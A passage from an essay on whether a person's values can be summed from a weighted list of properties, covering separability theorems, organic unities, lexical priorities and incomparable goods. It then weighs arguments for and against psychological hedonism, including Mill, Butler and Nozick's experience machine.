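A long property list can also count the same thing twice. Suppose Nora gives 10 points to friendship and also counts the pleasure she gets from her friends. If she values friendship only for that pleasure, she has counted the pleasure twice, and a hedonist would be right to remove friendship from the list. To find out whether she values it for anything else, she has to compare histories that give her the same pleasure but differ in the friendship. The friend's weight of 10 in the pill example must therefore exclude any enjoyment he brings her.

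### When a ranking comes from a sum

Some rankings can't be produced by adding up separate contributions. Suppose Nora's list gives the pleasure levels of herself and three friends, and she wants them to be equal. She prefers (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 8), and (8, 8, 8, 8) to (8, 8, 8, 2). If V4 is the contribution of the fourth person's pleasure to a sum, V4(2) would have to be greater than V4(8) to fit her first preference and smaller to fit her second.

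These preferences are not weakly separable. Preferences are weakly separable if the ranking of any two lists that differ in only one position doesn't depend on the other positions. They are strongly separable if the ranking of any two lists doesn't depend on the positions where they agree. Suppose a renter prefers a central flat of 50 square metres to a beach flat of 40 when both cost £500, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. This violates strong separability, because the rent affects the ranking even though it is the same for both flats. It doesn't violate weak separability, because the flats differ in two positions, size and location.

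An additive function requires strong separability, because the entries that two lists share contribute equally to both totals and cancel out. In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960), the economist Gérard Debreu proved that strong separability is also sufficient under certain conditions. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, gives a slightly more general version. Suppose that at least three properties make a difference to the ranking, and that each property varies without gaps, as temperature does. Then a continuous additive utility function represents the person's preferences if and only if they meet four conditions:

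- Completeness: given any two lists, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if she prefers one list to another, a small enough change in either doesn't reverse her preference.
- Strong separability.

The function is then unique except for its unit and zero point. Von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained the same degree of uniqueness from preferences among gambles, but Debreu's theorem needs only preferences among outcomes that are certain.

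Addition matters less than it seems, because other operations can produce the same ranking. Multiplying length by width ranks rectangular rooms by floor area, and adding the logarithms of length and width ranks them in the same order. Schwarz therefore regards separability, a condition that doesn't involve numbers, as the real constraint.

The requirement of three properties matters for hedonism, because a hedonist's list has only two entries, pleasure and pain. Suppose a hedonist likes a balance between pleasure and comfort, by which she means freedom from pain. She scores a history by adding its pleasure to its comfort and then adding whichever of the two is smaller. She always prefers more of either, so her preferences are strongly separable. Pleasure 4 with comfort 1 scores 6, and so does pleasure 2 with comfort 2. Pleasure 2 with comfort 3 scores 7, and so does pleasure 5 with comfort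 1. If separate subvalues P and C could represent her ranking, then

P(4) + C(1) = P(2) + C(2)

P(2) + C(3) = P(5) + C(1).

Adding these equations and cancelling gives P(4) + C(3) = P(5) + C(2), so she should be indifferent between pleasure 4 with comfort 3 and pleasure 5 with comfort 2. But they score 10 and 9. Wakker's version of the theorem for two properties excludes such cases by adding the Thomsen condition, which requires indifferences like the first two to imply the third.

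Debreu's theorem doesn't apply to a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a friend is alive, because they have no values in between. Mathematicians have studied the same question about probability, asking whether a ranking of events by likelihood always comes from numerical probabilities. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg answered it in 1959, as Edelman, Gvozdeva and Slinko (2011) report in *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders*. Applied to preferences, the 1959 result means that strong separability guarantees weights for up to four desirable yes-or-no properties, but not for five or more.

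Edelman and colleagues give an example that starts from the weights 7, 10, 16, 20 and 22. Call the properties A, B, C, D and E. By these weights, D alone (20) ranks above A and B together (17). Now suppose that someone prefers A and B to D, and still does when C, E or both are added to each side, but otherwise keeps the original ranking. No other combination falls between the ones she has swapped, so her preferences are still strongly separable. But she also still ranks

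- B and C below A and D (26 against 27 by the original weights)
- A and E below B and D (29 against 30)
- A, B and D below C and E (37 against 38).

If new weights a, b, c, d and e fitted her ranking, we could add these three inequalities and cancel the terms that appear on both sides. This would give a + b < d, which contradicts her preference for A and B together over D.

With five properties, there is always a set of weights that never reverses her ranking, though it may give equal totals to combinations she doesn't rank equally. With six, there may be no such set. Wakker points out that the exact conditions for finite lists form an infinite sequence, so there is no straightforward way to test them. Ten weights are much simpler than 1,024 numbers, but a person's preferences can be orderly and still not fit any set of ten weights.

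Weights that rank outcomes correctly may still rank gambles incorrectly. In the table of pain and admiration, a weight of 3 for admiration and 2 for freedom from pain would put the four combinations in the right order. Suppose Nora can choose between two coin tosses. The first makes her pain-free and admired on heads, and leaves her in pain without admiration on tails, for an average utility of (5 − 5)/2 = 0. The second gives her both pain and admiration on heads and neither on tails, for an average of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Any additive function would rate the two tosses equally, because each gives her an even chance of pain and an even chance of admiration. But by the utilities in the table, she prefers the second, which ensures that she is either admired or free from pain.

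### Wholes that differ from the sum of their parts

Philosophers often reject additivity for another reason. In 1903, G. E. Moore argued that we shouldn't assume the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, and he called a whole whose value differs from that sum an "organic unity". Brown mentions the familiar example of tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish. Heathwood introduces the idea in *Organic Unities* (2013) by asking whether the value of a life is the sum of the values of its days, and Velleman's uphill and downhill lives suggest that it isn't.

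Many people's lists include both pleasure and suffering, and sometimes one person takes pleasure in another's suffering. Suppose Nora gives a weight of 3 to a neighbour's enjoyment and −5 to a stranger's injury. If the neighbour enjoys watching the stranger get hurt, the sum is −2, which is better than the −5 for an injury that nobody enjoys. But Nora may think the enjoyment makes the history worse, and rate it at −7.

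Nora can repair the sum by adding the entry "someone enjoys another's suffering" with a weight of −5, which lowers the total from −2 to 3 − 5 − 5 = −7. The new entry describes how the enjoyment relates to the suffering. If the neighbour is laughing at a comedy while the stranger gets hurt in another town, the two original properties are present but the new one isn't, and −2 may be the right total. A psychological hedonist has no such entry. If Nora wanted only her own pleasure, she would value the pleasure of watching someone get hurt as much as any other pleasure of the same size.

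Schwarz thinks this kind of repair is always the right response. He likes riding his bike and listening to music but dislikes doing both at once, because he also cares about being able to focus on what he is doing. Brown discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better when a virtuous person has it and worse when a vicious person does. Schwarz explains this by adding a further value, that people get what they deserve. He argues that if someone has an intrinsic desire for something, more of it should always be an improvement when everything else she cares about stays the same, so when it isn't, something is missing from the list.

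These explanations are convincing when the new entry also accounts for other cases. If Schwarz cares about focus, he should also dislike reading in a noisy room. An entry that covers only the case that prompted it restates the exception without explaining it.

Brown shows that such repairs can always succeed if there is no limit on what counts as a part. Suppose someone holds the view inspired by Kant and values the four combinations of character and happiness as follows: 6 for virtuous and happy, 1 for virtuous and unhappy, −3 for vicious and happy, and −1 for vicious and unhappy. No sum of one number for virtue and one for happiness can fit, because happiness adds 5 in one case and subtracts 2 in the other. But we can instead give a value to each of these propositions about the person:

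| Proposition | Value |
|---|---|
| Not both virtuous and happy | −5 |
| Not both virtuous and unhappy | 0 |
| Not both vicious and happy | 4 |
| Not both vicious and unhappy | 2 |

Three of these are true of a virtuous and happy person, and their values add up to 0 + 4 + 2 = 6. The other totals, 1, −3 and −1, are also correct. Other values for the same propositions would fit almost any other view. But a list of four entries for four combinations is no shorter than giving each combination its own value, and nobody would recognise these entries as things they want.

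The claim that value is additive therefore has little content unless the list is short and its entries are things people care about. If every combination of two or more properties needed its own entry, a list of 10 entries would grow to 1,023. Schwarz accepts that in the worst case the only bearer of value would be a complete description of everything that matters, but he thinks most people's values can be divided up. Robbie, a commenter on his essay, worried that a compound entry such as "happiness in relation to desert" might have gaps in its possible values, in which case the theorems about sums would not apply. He also suggested that adding further possible histories might fill the gaps.

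Philosophers can also go wrong by assuming additivity without noticing. James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One drowns him, while the other finds him already drowning and watches him die. Neither seems morally worse, and Rachels inferred that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in euthanasia either. According to Brown, Shelly Kagan argued in *The additive fallacy* (1988) that such arguments rely on the unstated assumption that a feature contributes the same amount in every case. The same assumption could lead someone to leave a property off the list because it doesn't matter in one case. Nora may not care whether her belief about the number of tiles on a ceiling is true, but she may still care whether her belief that her friend is alive is true.

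### Absolute priorities and incomparable goods

Some people say that no amount of pleasure could make up for a friend's death. If all the properties on a list are yes-or-no, weights can express such absolute priorities. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, for example, each property outweighs all the lower-weighted ones combined.

If pleasure has no upper limit and each unit counts equally, no finite weight on the friend's life can outweigh every possible amount of pleasure. A different function can still give the right order. Suppose Nora gets 10 units of utility if her friend is alive, plus p/(1 + p), where p is her pleasure. Because p/(1 + p) is always below 1, pleasure only affects the order of histories in which the friend's fate is the same. But this function ranks some gambles wrongly. Raising her friend's chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1 units of expected utility, while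 the first unit of pleasure adds 0.5, so Nora would choose the pleasure. If his survival had absolute priority for her, she would choose the higher chance of saving him.

If the property with priority also varies continuously, no real-valued utility function can represent the preferences, even without gambles. Suppose Nora always prefers better health for Paul, however slight the improvement, and considers her own pleasure only when his health is the same. At each level of his health, one unit of pleasure for her must have a higher utility than none, so there is an interval between the two utilities. The intervals for different levels of health can't overlap, because she prefers better health for him whatever her own pleasure. Every interval contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of health. But a continuous quantity has more levels than there are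 fractions, so no such function exists.

Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that a list of numbers can represent rankings that a single number can't. He ordered the lists like words in a dictionary, so that the second number matters only if the first numbers are equal. In Nora's list, the first number would measure Paul's health and the second her own pleasure.

Goods may also be incomparable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may have no preference between them and yet not find them equally good. If they were equally good, an extra £100 a year in one country should make her prefer it, but she may still be unable to choose. A single utility function can't represent this, because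 it gives each option a real number, and two real numbers are either equal or one is larger.

A hedonist could answer that she doesn't know which life would be more pleasant, and that £100 isn't enough to settle it. The small improvement shows that she isn't indifferent, but it doesn't distinguish incomparability from uncertainty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments as evidence that people's preferences really are incomplete, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximate. They want AI systems that learn people's preferences to be able to represent this incompleteness, and suggest giving separate values separate numbers, or using intervals. If the weight of a friend's life is somewhere between 4 and 9, the cure pill scores between 6 and 11 against the illusion's 8, so Nora's values don't settle which is better. If the weight is between 8 and 12, the cure scores at least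 10 and is better whatever the exact weight.

### Properties that count only in some contexts

All of these methods assume that the same properties count every time a person chooses. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Where do preferences come from?*, drop that assumption. In their theory, a person forms preferences by focusing on the properties of the alternatives that are "motivationally salient" to her, and which properties are salient can change over time. Someone who has suffered from gallstones may start to choose food for its healthiness and stop caring whether it tastes rich. Her weighing relation, a ranking of combinations of properties, stays the same.

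Their main example is a choice among four cakes, which may or may not be sweet and may or may not be healthy. The person's weighing relation puts sweet and healthy together at the top, followed by healthy alone, sweet alone and neither. That one ranking produces four different sets of preferences:

| Salient properties | Ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet healthy, then plain healthy, then sweet unhealthy, then plain unhealthy |
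| Sweetness only | Both sweet cakes tie above both plain ones |
| Health only | Both healthy cakes tie above both unhealthy ones |
| Neither | All four tie |

Two axioms lead to this structure. The first is that people are indifferent between alternatives with the same salient properties. The second is that when a property becomes salient, the preference between two alternatives doesn't change if neither has that property. Dietrich and List prove that if the overlap of any two possible sets of salient properties is also a possible set, these axioms hold exactly when a single weighing relation underlies all the person's preferences. Under a stronger version of the second axiom, the preference also doesn't change if both alternatives have the newly salient property. This version leads to separable weighing if every subset of a possible set is also possible. Dietrich and List don't adopt it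 in general because they want to allow properties to interact.

If they are right, Nora might choose the cure when she is at Paul's bedside and the illusion when she is in a clinic that advertises relief from grief, even though she weighs his life against her pleasure the same way in both places. A choice that looks purely hedonistic would then show only which property was salient at the time.

The theory could explain almost anything unless someone specified in advance which properties would be salient. Dietrich and List answer that any of several extra assumptions makes it testable. For instance, if at most three properties can be salient at once, a person can't distinguish more than 2³ = 8 levels of preference in one context. They treat salience as a basic notion and leave psychologists to determine whether it depends on attention, emotion, understanding or simple awareness.

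In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz sees the theory as a flexible form of multi-attribute utility theory. He objects that it doesn't explain what makes a property "selected", his word for salient. Suppose you prefer coffee in a red cup to peppermint tea in a blue one because of the taste. A theory on which you selected only the colour of the cup would predict the same choice, though the colour isn't your reason. Even if you still chose coffee after the cups were swapped, a defender of the colour theory could say that the swap created a new context with a new selection. Schwarz suggests defining the selected properties as the reasons for a person's preference. Taste is then the selected property, but the theory can't also explain what a reason is, and its connection with attention becomes unclear.

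He also doubts its explanation of framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same outcome is described differently. To explain these effects, the theory would have to treat two descriptions of one fact as different properties. A complete history might then not determine a single list, because the list would also depend on how the history was described.

Schwarz distinguishes these reasons from another kind. Someone may say that she is carrying an umbrella because it is raining, but she doesn't care about rain for its own sake. She wants to stay warm and dry, and the umbrella will help because it is raining. People mention many facts like this when they explain their choices, so counting the reasons they give would make their property lists look much longer than they are.

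## The case for pleasure and pain as the only ultimate desires

Psychological hedonists think that people care about friendship, knowledge and fairness only because these things lead to pleasure or prevent pain. Similarly, the woman with the umbrella cares about rain only because it would make her wet, which is unpleasant. Nothing further explains why she wants to avoid what is unpleasant. If hedonists are right, friendship, knowledge and fairness should be removed from Nora's property list, leaving only her own pleasure and pain.

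### Four versions of hedonism

A standard counterexample in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades. Hedonists can give at least four different accounts of what she wants.

In the most familiar version of psychological hedonism, people aim at their own future pleasure. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, calls this inferential hedonism, because a person wants anything other than pleasure only if she has inferred that getting it will please her or spare her pain. A soldier who dies to save her comrades must then expect some benefit from dying. She might believe in a joyful afterlife, or look forward to half a second of pride in her heroism. More plausibly, she dreads the remorse she would feel if she lived. Suppose she expects 50 units of pain from dying, and 100 units of pleasure and 200 of remorse from surviving.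 Dying scores −50 and surviving −100, so she chooses to die. But if she came to believe that a drug would prevent the remorse, surviving would score 100, and on this view she would let her comrades die.

Another version is that people do whatever is most pleasant, or least painful, to think of when they choose. Perhaps the soldier can't bear the thought of her comrades dying, and the thought of them going home makes her glad. She will then save them even if she expects no pleasure afterwards and knows a drug would prevent any remorse. The drug would change her choice only if it changed how she feels now about the two prospects.

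Some hedonists might claim only that every desire began as a desire for pleasure. As a recruit, the soldier may have sought her comrades' company because it was fun, and only later come to care about them for their own sake. Garson accepts that an instrumental desire can turn into an ultimate one. The hedonists' claim implies that her concern for her comrades grew out of something she once wanted only for pleasure, but it implies nothing about what she expects to feel when she dies.

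Garson defends reinforcement hedonism, the view that pleasure keeps desires alive. A person may want anything for its own sake, but the desire will soon fade unless she gets pleasure from satisfying it or from imagining that she has. A monk who never has sex, for example, may desire it all his life because he enjoys thinking about it. The soldier can likewise want her comrades to live for their own sake. But if the thought of their safety had stopped pleasing her long before the battle, she would have lost the desire by then.

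Only the version about future pleasure is a claim about what people ultimately desire and reduces Nora's list to two entries. The other versions are compatible with someone having fifty ultimate desires. She could act on whichever thought pleased her most, could have acquired all fifty desires through pleasure, and could keep them only because they still please her.

The strongest form of the future-pleasure version doesn't require people to calculate, or even to be aware of what they expect. According to Garson, the philosopher Stephen Stich suggested that a parent might believe that caring for a child will bring pleasure, and hold that belief so firmly that no evidence could dislodge it. Such a parent would look after the child as reliably as one who wanted the child to do well for its own sake.

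### Where desires start and where reasons stop

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, supported this view by pointing to newborn animals, which seek pleasure and avoid pain before anyone teaches them what to want. Feldblyum explains in *Classic Hedonism Reconsidered* that the Epicureans regarded pleasure and pain as impressions of a person's internal state, comparable to our impressions of a fire's heat or a dog's bark. A newborn has these feelings before it has any opinions, so its behaviour might reveal what people want by nature.

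But a baby who turns towards the breast might want milk, or want the pleasure of milk, or be acting on reflex. The Stoics thought that a newborn's first impulse is to preserve itself, and Seneca cited the infant who keeps trying to stand even though he falls and cries. Even if Epicurus was right about newborns, adults may want things that a newborn can't conceive of, such as a fair trial. His observation is better evidence that desires begin with pleasure than that they never extend beyond it.

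Hedonists can also argue that explanations of desire stop at pleasure. If Nora plays chess because she enjoys it, nobody asks why she wants to enjoy herself. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies discusses Warren Quinn's thought experiment about a man who tries to turn on every radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do it to hear anything. His behaviour seems pointless, but it would make sense if he enjoyed it.

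Other answers can make sense of an action too. Quinn thought the man didn't see turning on radios as leading to anything good, and that good need not be pleasure. Nora's wish that Paul be well seems to explain her visit completely. A hedonist can always add that she wishes it for her own pleasure, but that doesn't make it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about several cases, including a dying person who fights to stay alive while expecting much pain and little or no pleasure. A hedonist may say that this person secretly expects more pleasure than they admit, but would need evidence.

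The argument from simplicity is that a theory with two ultimate desires is better than one with many if both explain people's behaviour equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who traced every action to the desire for survival, or to the desire for self-improvement, could claim the same advantage. Either theory would need only one ultimate desire.

A shorter list of ultimate desires also requires more beliefs. Suppose Nora pursues fifteen kinds of thing besides pleasure and freedom from pain. If she wants all seventeen for their own sake, she has seventeen ultimate desires. If she wants only pleasure and freedom from pain for their own sake, she has two, but she also needs fifteen beliefs that the other things will please her or spare her pain, and fifteen resulting instrumental desires. A hedonist could answer that she would learn those beliefs from experience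 anyway. We would then have to find out whether she stops wanting the fifteen things when she stops believing that they will please her, which we can't do by comparing the simplicity of the two accounts.

### Mill's claim that desire and pleasure are inseparable

In *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill needed psychological hedonism for an argument about value. He held that happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end. He thought nobody can prove this by reasoning from other truths, because claims about ultimate ends are first principles. In his view, our only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, just as our only proof that an object is visible is that people see it.

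G. E. Moore objected that "visible" means able to be seen, while "desirable" means worthy of desire. Feldblyum reads Mill more charitably, as saying that what people pursue is our only evidence about what is worth pursuing, and that this evidence is fallible.

Mill recognised that, even on this reading, the fact that people desire pleasure shows only that pleasure is one good. To show that it is the only one, he had to argue that people desire nothing else for its own sake. He claimed that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are "two parts of the same phenomenon", and that nobody can desire anything "except in proportion as the idea of it is pleasant". He invited readers to check this by observing themselves and other people.

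Nora may well agree that she finds the idea of Paul's recovery pleasant. But she might want him to recover for the sake of pleasure she expects to feel later, or because the idea pleases her now. Or the idea might please her because she already wants him to recover. Mill's observation fits all three explanations. And if self-observation is the test, it should also count as evidence when people find that they want their children to do well for the children's sake.

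Garson points out that someone can want revenge badly and enjoy imagining it while knowing that taking it probably wouldn't be enjoyable. This fits Mill's words, because the idea of revenge is pleasant. But if Mill meant that people aim only at future pleasure, the example is awkward for him unless the avenger expects revenge to relieve some pain.

### Butler's objection

People normally feel satisfied when they get what they want, and some infer that satisfaction was what they wanted all along. The eighteenth-century clergyman Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, used the same satisfaction as evidence against hedonism. Applied to Nora's visit, his argument has four steps:

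1. Nora is pleased when she cheers Paul up.
2. She would not be pleased if she hadn't wanted him to be cheerful. Similarly, nobody would enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone if they had no appetite for food.
3. Her pleasure therefore depends on a desire that she already had.
4. So the pleasure can't explain the desire, and she wants Paul to be cheerful for his own sake.

The second step is plausible for some pleasures but not all. In *Butler's Stone*, Tilley (2018) notes that a cool breeze or a colourful sunset can please someone who wasn't hoping for one. Butler went further and argued that a person who had only self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, could enjoy nothing. This claim is too strong if such a person could still enjoy the breeze.

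The main problem with Butler's argument is the last step. Sober (1992) argued that Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism concerns why they want it. Nora's pleasure comes after her desire, but her expectation of pleasure could come before it. She might believe that cheering Paul up would make her feel good, come to want to do it for that reason, succeed, and feel good because she succeeded. Butler's first three steps would then be true of her, even though her only ultimate desire was for pleasure.

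A merely instrumental desire can produce satisfaction. Smithies discusses a man, Bob, who has to walk a long way in the hot sun to buy beer. Bob doesn't want the walk for its own sake, yet he may be pleased to find a way round a parade that is blocking his route. Nora's satisfaction therefore shows that she wanted to cheer Paul up, but not that this desire was ultimate.

The Scottish jurist Lord Kames tried to improve the argument in 1751. He reasoned that if Nora would get no gratification from helping unless she wanted to help, she can't expect any gratification until she has that desire. Tilley answers that she can, because someone she trusts might tell her that helping is rewarding, or helping might resemble things that have pleased her before. He also rejects the weaker claim that she can't have strong evidence of the pleasure until she has the desire. He argues that a long record of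 pleasure from similar things would be strong evidence.

Some philosophers think Butler was attacking a different view, reductive hedonism, according to which every desire is literally a desire for pleasure. On this view, someone who says she wants a new watch really wants the pleasure she connects with owning one. Tilley knows of hardly anyone who has clearly defended this view, and argues that Butler's objection wouldn't refute it anyway. A reductive hedonist would take "Nora wanted Paul to be cheerful" to mean that she wanted the pleasure she connects with his being cheerful. To insist that she wanted only his cheerfulness would assume what Butler was trying to prove.

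Butler's observation does, however, undermine the inference from satisfaction to hedonism. The best case for that inference is that hedonism explains why satisfying a desire is normally pleasant, because people want only what they expect to enjoy and are usually right about what they will enjoy. But if Butler is right that getting what one wants can itself produce pleasure, as Tilley finds plausible, we don't need hedonism to explain the pleasure. Nora would be pleased by Paul's recovery whether she wanted it for his sake or her own. Her pleasure is about equally likely on either hypothesis, so it gives us little reason to prefer one.

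### Pleasure in the nature of desire

Smithies also starts from Mill's remarks, but he uses them to explain what desire is. In his hedonic theory of desire, wanting something means feeling pleasure, or being disposed to feel it, when one imagines that thing. It can also mean feeling displeasure when one imagines not getting it. The more pleasure someone is disposed to feel when imagining a thing, the more she wants it.

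The philosopher Galen Strawson had earlier linked desire to the pleasure people feel when they believe they have got what they want. Smithies objects with the case of Charlotte, who once saw an unusual sport on television and wants to see it again, but only because she doesn't know whether she ever will. She would lose interest if she learned either that she would get the chance or that she wouldn't. Learning that she will see the game wouldn't please her, but she enjoys imagining it now.

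The pleasure must be in the thing imagined, not just in the act of imagining it. People enjoy imagining the gruesome scenes of a horror film without wanting to live through them. If thinking about rain gave someone a pleasant tingle in her toes, it wouldn't follow that she wanted rain.

The usual rival theory is that wanting something means being disposed to do what you believe will bring it about. Smithies thinks the man with the radios is a counterexample, because he has the disposition but no desire. Strawson's Weather Watchers are a counterexample of the opposite kind. They are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground and unable to act, who can still want the sun to shine. Smithies adds that his theory explains how people know what they want. Someone deciding whether she wants another glass of wine can imagine having one and notice how she feels.

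The theory may seem to imply desires that people don't have. A man might enjoy the fantasy of leaving his job and family to live alone in the woods, yet deny that he wants to do it. Smithies replies that he does want to, but much less than he wants to stay. The theory may also miss some desires. The philosopher Fred Feldman describes a man who does his duty for its own sake and gets no pleasure from it. Smithies concludes that if the thought of doing his duty doesn't please him and the thought of failing to do it doesn't trouble him, he has no desire to do it and acts only because he believes it is right. If so, a list of everything the man desires would leave out a belief that determines what he does.

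Even if Smithies is right that every desire involves pleasure, people may still want things other than pleasure. In the choice between the two pills, the illusion would give Nora more pleasure afterwards, but she may take more pleasure now in imagining her friend cured. According to Smithies's theory, she then wants the cure more. She wants her friend to recover, and her pleasure in imagining the recovery is part of wanting it.

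Smithies says that people want many things besides pleasure for their own sake, and that parents can enjoy caring for their children without doing it for the enjoyment. His theory is therefore compatible with a list of a hundred entries, if Nora takes pleasure in imagining a hundred kinds of thing. It is also compatible with psychological hedonism, which would be true of someone who took intrinsic pleasure only in imagining her own pleasure and freedom from pain.

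Other philosophers explain pleasure in terms of desire. In Heathwood's theory, to be pleased that something is so is to want it to be so while believing that it is. Smithies objects that a depressed person could want to watch a game, know she is watching it, and feel nothing. Whichever theory is right, the close connection Mill noticed between pleasure and desire doesn't make pleasure the only thing people want.

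### Whether any evidence could count against hedonism

A hedonist can explain almost any choice after the fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines someone choosing between wrestling training, which they think will damage their knees, and staying at home to eat linguine. If they stay, a hedonist can say they wanted a pleasant evening, and if they go, that they wanted to avoid feeling lazy. Karl Popper complained that psychoanalysis was untestable for a similar reason. Hedonists can avoid the complaint by making predictions in advance, but then they face many apparent counterexamples, such as the soldier and the dying person.

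Evidence for a weaker claim can make hedonism look better supported than it is. Murphy and Eaves (2016), in *Exercising for the Pleasure and for the Pain of It*, distinguish ultimate hedonism, in which pleasure and pain are the only basic motives, from partial hedonism, which allows others. They complain that psychologists often don't say which they mean, and cite several who consider the ultimate form unfalsifiable. They also describe research in which inactive adults' feelings during moderate exercise predicted how active they were six and twelve months later. This supports partial hedonism, but we would also expect it if pleasure were one entry on a long list.

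Hedonism becomes true by definition if "pleasure" means whatever people are ultimately moved by. Butler discussed a similar move, in which every action counts as self-love because a person's desires, and the satisfaction of fulfilling them, are her own. He replied that people don't talk this way, and that we would still need different words for someone who coolly calculates his own advantage and someone who ruins himself to help a friend or harm an enemy. Similarly, if we called everything Nora wants "pleasure", we would still need to distinguish Paul's being alive from her believing that he is, and her list would be as long as before.

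A long list that keeps growing to fit people's choices is no easier to test. Both sides therefore have to commit themselves in advance, and hedonists need a way to measure pleasure that doesn't depend on what people choose. They might ask people how they feel and what they expect to feel. Each version of hedonism would then have possible counterexamples:

| Version | What would count against it |
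|---|---|
| People aim at their own future pleasure | Someone wants a thing although she believes that it will neither please her nor spare her any pain |
| People do what is most pleasant to think of now | Someone repeatedly chooses an option that she finds less pleasant to think of than the alternative |
| Every desire began as a desire for pleasure | Someone has an ultimate desire that didn't grow out of any earlier desire for pleasure |
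| Pleasure keeps desires alive | A desire lasts long after both satisfying it and imagining it have stopped being pleasant |

Garson raises another possible counterexample to his own version. If a single brain process both strengthened desires and caused pleasure, pleasure would accompany the strengthening without causing it. He considers the evidence inconclusive.

Garson finds some support for his version in an experiment by the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson, who let a rat drink sugar water and made it nauseous some hours later. The rat still sought the sugar water the next time it could. It lost interest only after tasting it again and immediately feeling sick. Garson infers that pleasure and pain can change how much an animal values a goal without being the goal. But he concedes that the future-pleasure version could explain the result too, since the rat might have expected pleasure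 until the second taste.

Someone who wanted a thing but expected no pleasure or relief from it would be stronger evidence against the future-pleasure version. Garson knew of no well-documented case of someone strongly wanting a thing they believed would bring no pleasure at all, although research on wanting and liking comes close.

Even then, a hedonist could say that the person unconsciously believed the thing would please her. Stich's suggestion about entrenched beliefs makes hedonism hard to test because it allows this kind of reply. If the soldier trusts the drug to prevent her remorse and still dies for her comrades, a hedonist could say that part of her kept expecting remorse. To make the theory testable, hedonists have to say in advance what would change such expectations. Psychologists who study helping can then change what people expect to feel and observe whether they still help.

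## Choosing between pleasant experience and reality

Thought experiments can also separate what people expect to feel from what they expect to happen. The best known is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and revised in *The Examined Life* (1989). It would give people more pleasure than their real lives do, yet most people say they would refuse it.

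### The machine and its variants

In the 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes at length, the machine can give Nora any experiences she likes. She can feel exactly what it would be like to write a great poem, or to love someone who loves her back. She can plan these experiences herself or pick them from a library, and a random device can keep some of them uncertain. Once connected, she won't remember connecting, so she will think everything is real. She has to decide whether to connect for the rest of her life.

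Nozick added several conditions to exclude irrelevant reasons for refusing. The machine works perfectly. Friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide it, and everyone else can connect too, so nobody needs Nora to stay behind and help. She should compare the machine with an ordinary life, not with a life of torture. She should also ignore any brief distress about connecting and any doubts about whether the outside world exists.

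In the 1974 version, people come out of the machine every two years. Dan Weijers tested that version in a 2014 study, and 9% of those who refused gave a reason like "getting out every two years would be depressing". A hedonist could refuse for the same reason, so the 1989 version, which lasts for life, is a better test.

Weijers and others have also changed the story in ways that shouldn't matter if people are only comparing pleasure with reality. The main experiments are by Felipe De Brigard (2010), Weijers (2014), Rowland (2017), and Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports most of the results below, and *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes De Brigard's two cases.

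| Experimenters | Choice | Preferred life without the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Whether to connect to Nozick's 1974 machine | 84% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Whether to connect to a machine, described more briefly | 71% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Whether to take a pill that gives pleasant experiences | 47% |
| De Brigard | Whether to leave a machine for life in prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | Whether to leave a machine for a rich life in Monaco | about half |
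| Weijers | Which life is best for a stranger who has already spent half her life in a machine | 45% |
| Rowland | Which of two equally pleasant lives a stranger should choose | over 90% |

### What a refusal shows

As an argument against psychological hedonism, the thought experiment has four steps:

1. Nora believes that the machine would give her more pleasure and less pain than her real life.
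2. If she ultimately wanted only pleasure and freedom from pain, she would connect.
3. She refuses.
4. So she ultimately wants something else as well.

Psychological hedonism is a claim about everyone, so one such person would refute it. But Nora's refusal doesn't show what else she wants. Nozick suggested that we want to live our own lives, in contact with reality, rather than have a machine live them for us. Nora might instead want real friends, or knowledge, or to have actually written the poem. A list with the single extra entry "my experiences are of real things" would explain her refusal as well as a list with fifty extra entries.

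Philosophers have more often used the machine against prudential hedonism, which is about what is good for a person. Weijers counted 28 scholars who thought it refuted that view or similar ones. This use requires a further step, because people can want things that aren't good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that although most people value wealth, those who don't aren't necessarily mistaken. It says the argument is more convincing as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about reality because it is good for them. Prudential hedonists can then look for a better explanation.

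Some explanations of why people refuse the machine help prudential hedonists but create problems for psychological hedonists. One of Weijers's participants refused because "I have responsibilities to others", and a philosopher in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son". Both ignored Nozick's condition that nobody needs their help. A woman who refuses for her son's sake may agree that the machine would be best for her, so her refusal isn't evidence against prudential hedonism. But if she cares about her son for his own sake, psychological hedonism is false of her. She can't be trying to avoid years of guilt, because once connected she won't remember that she left him.

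### Distrust of the machine

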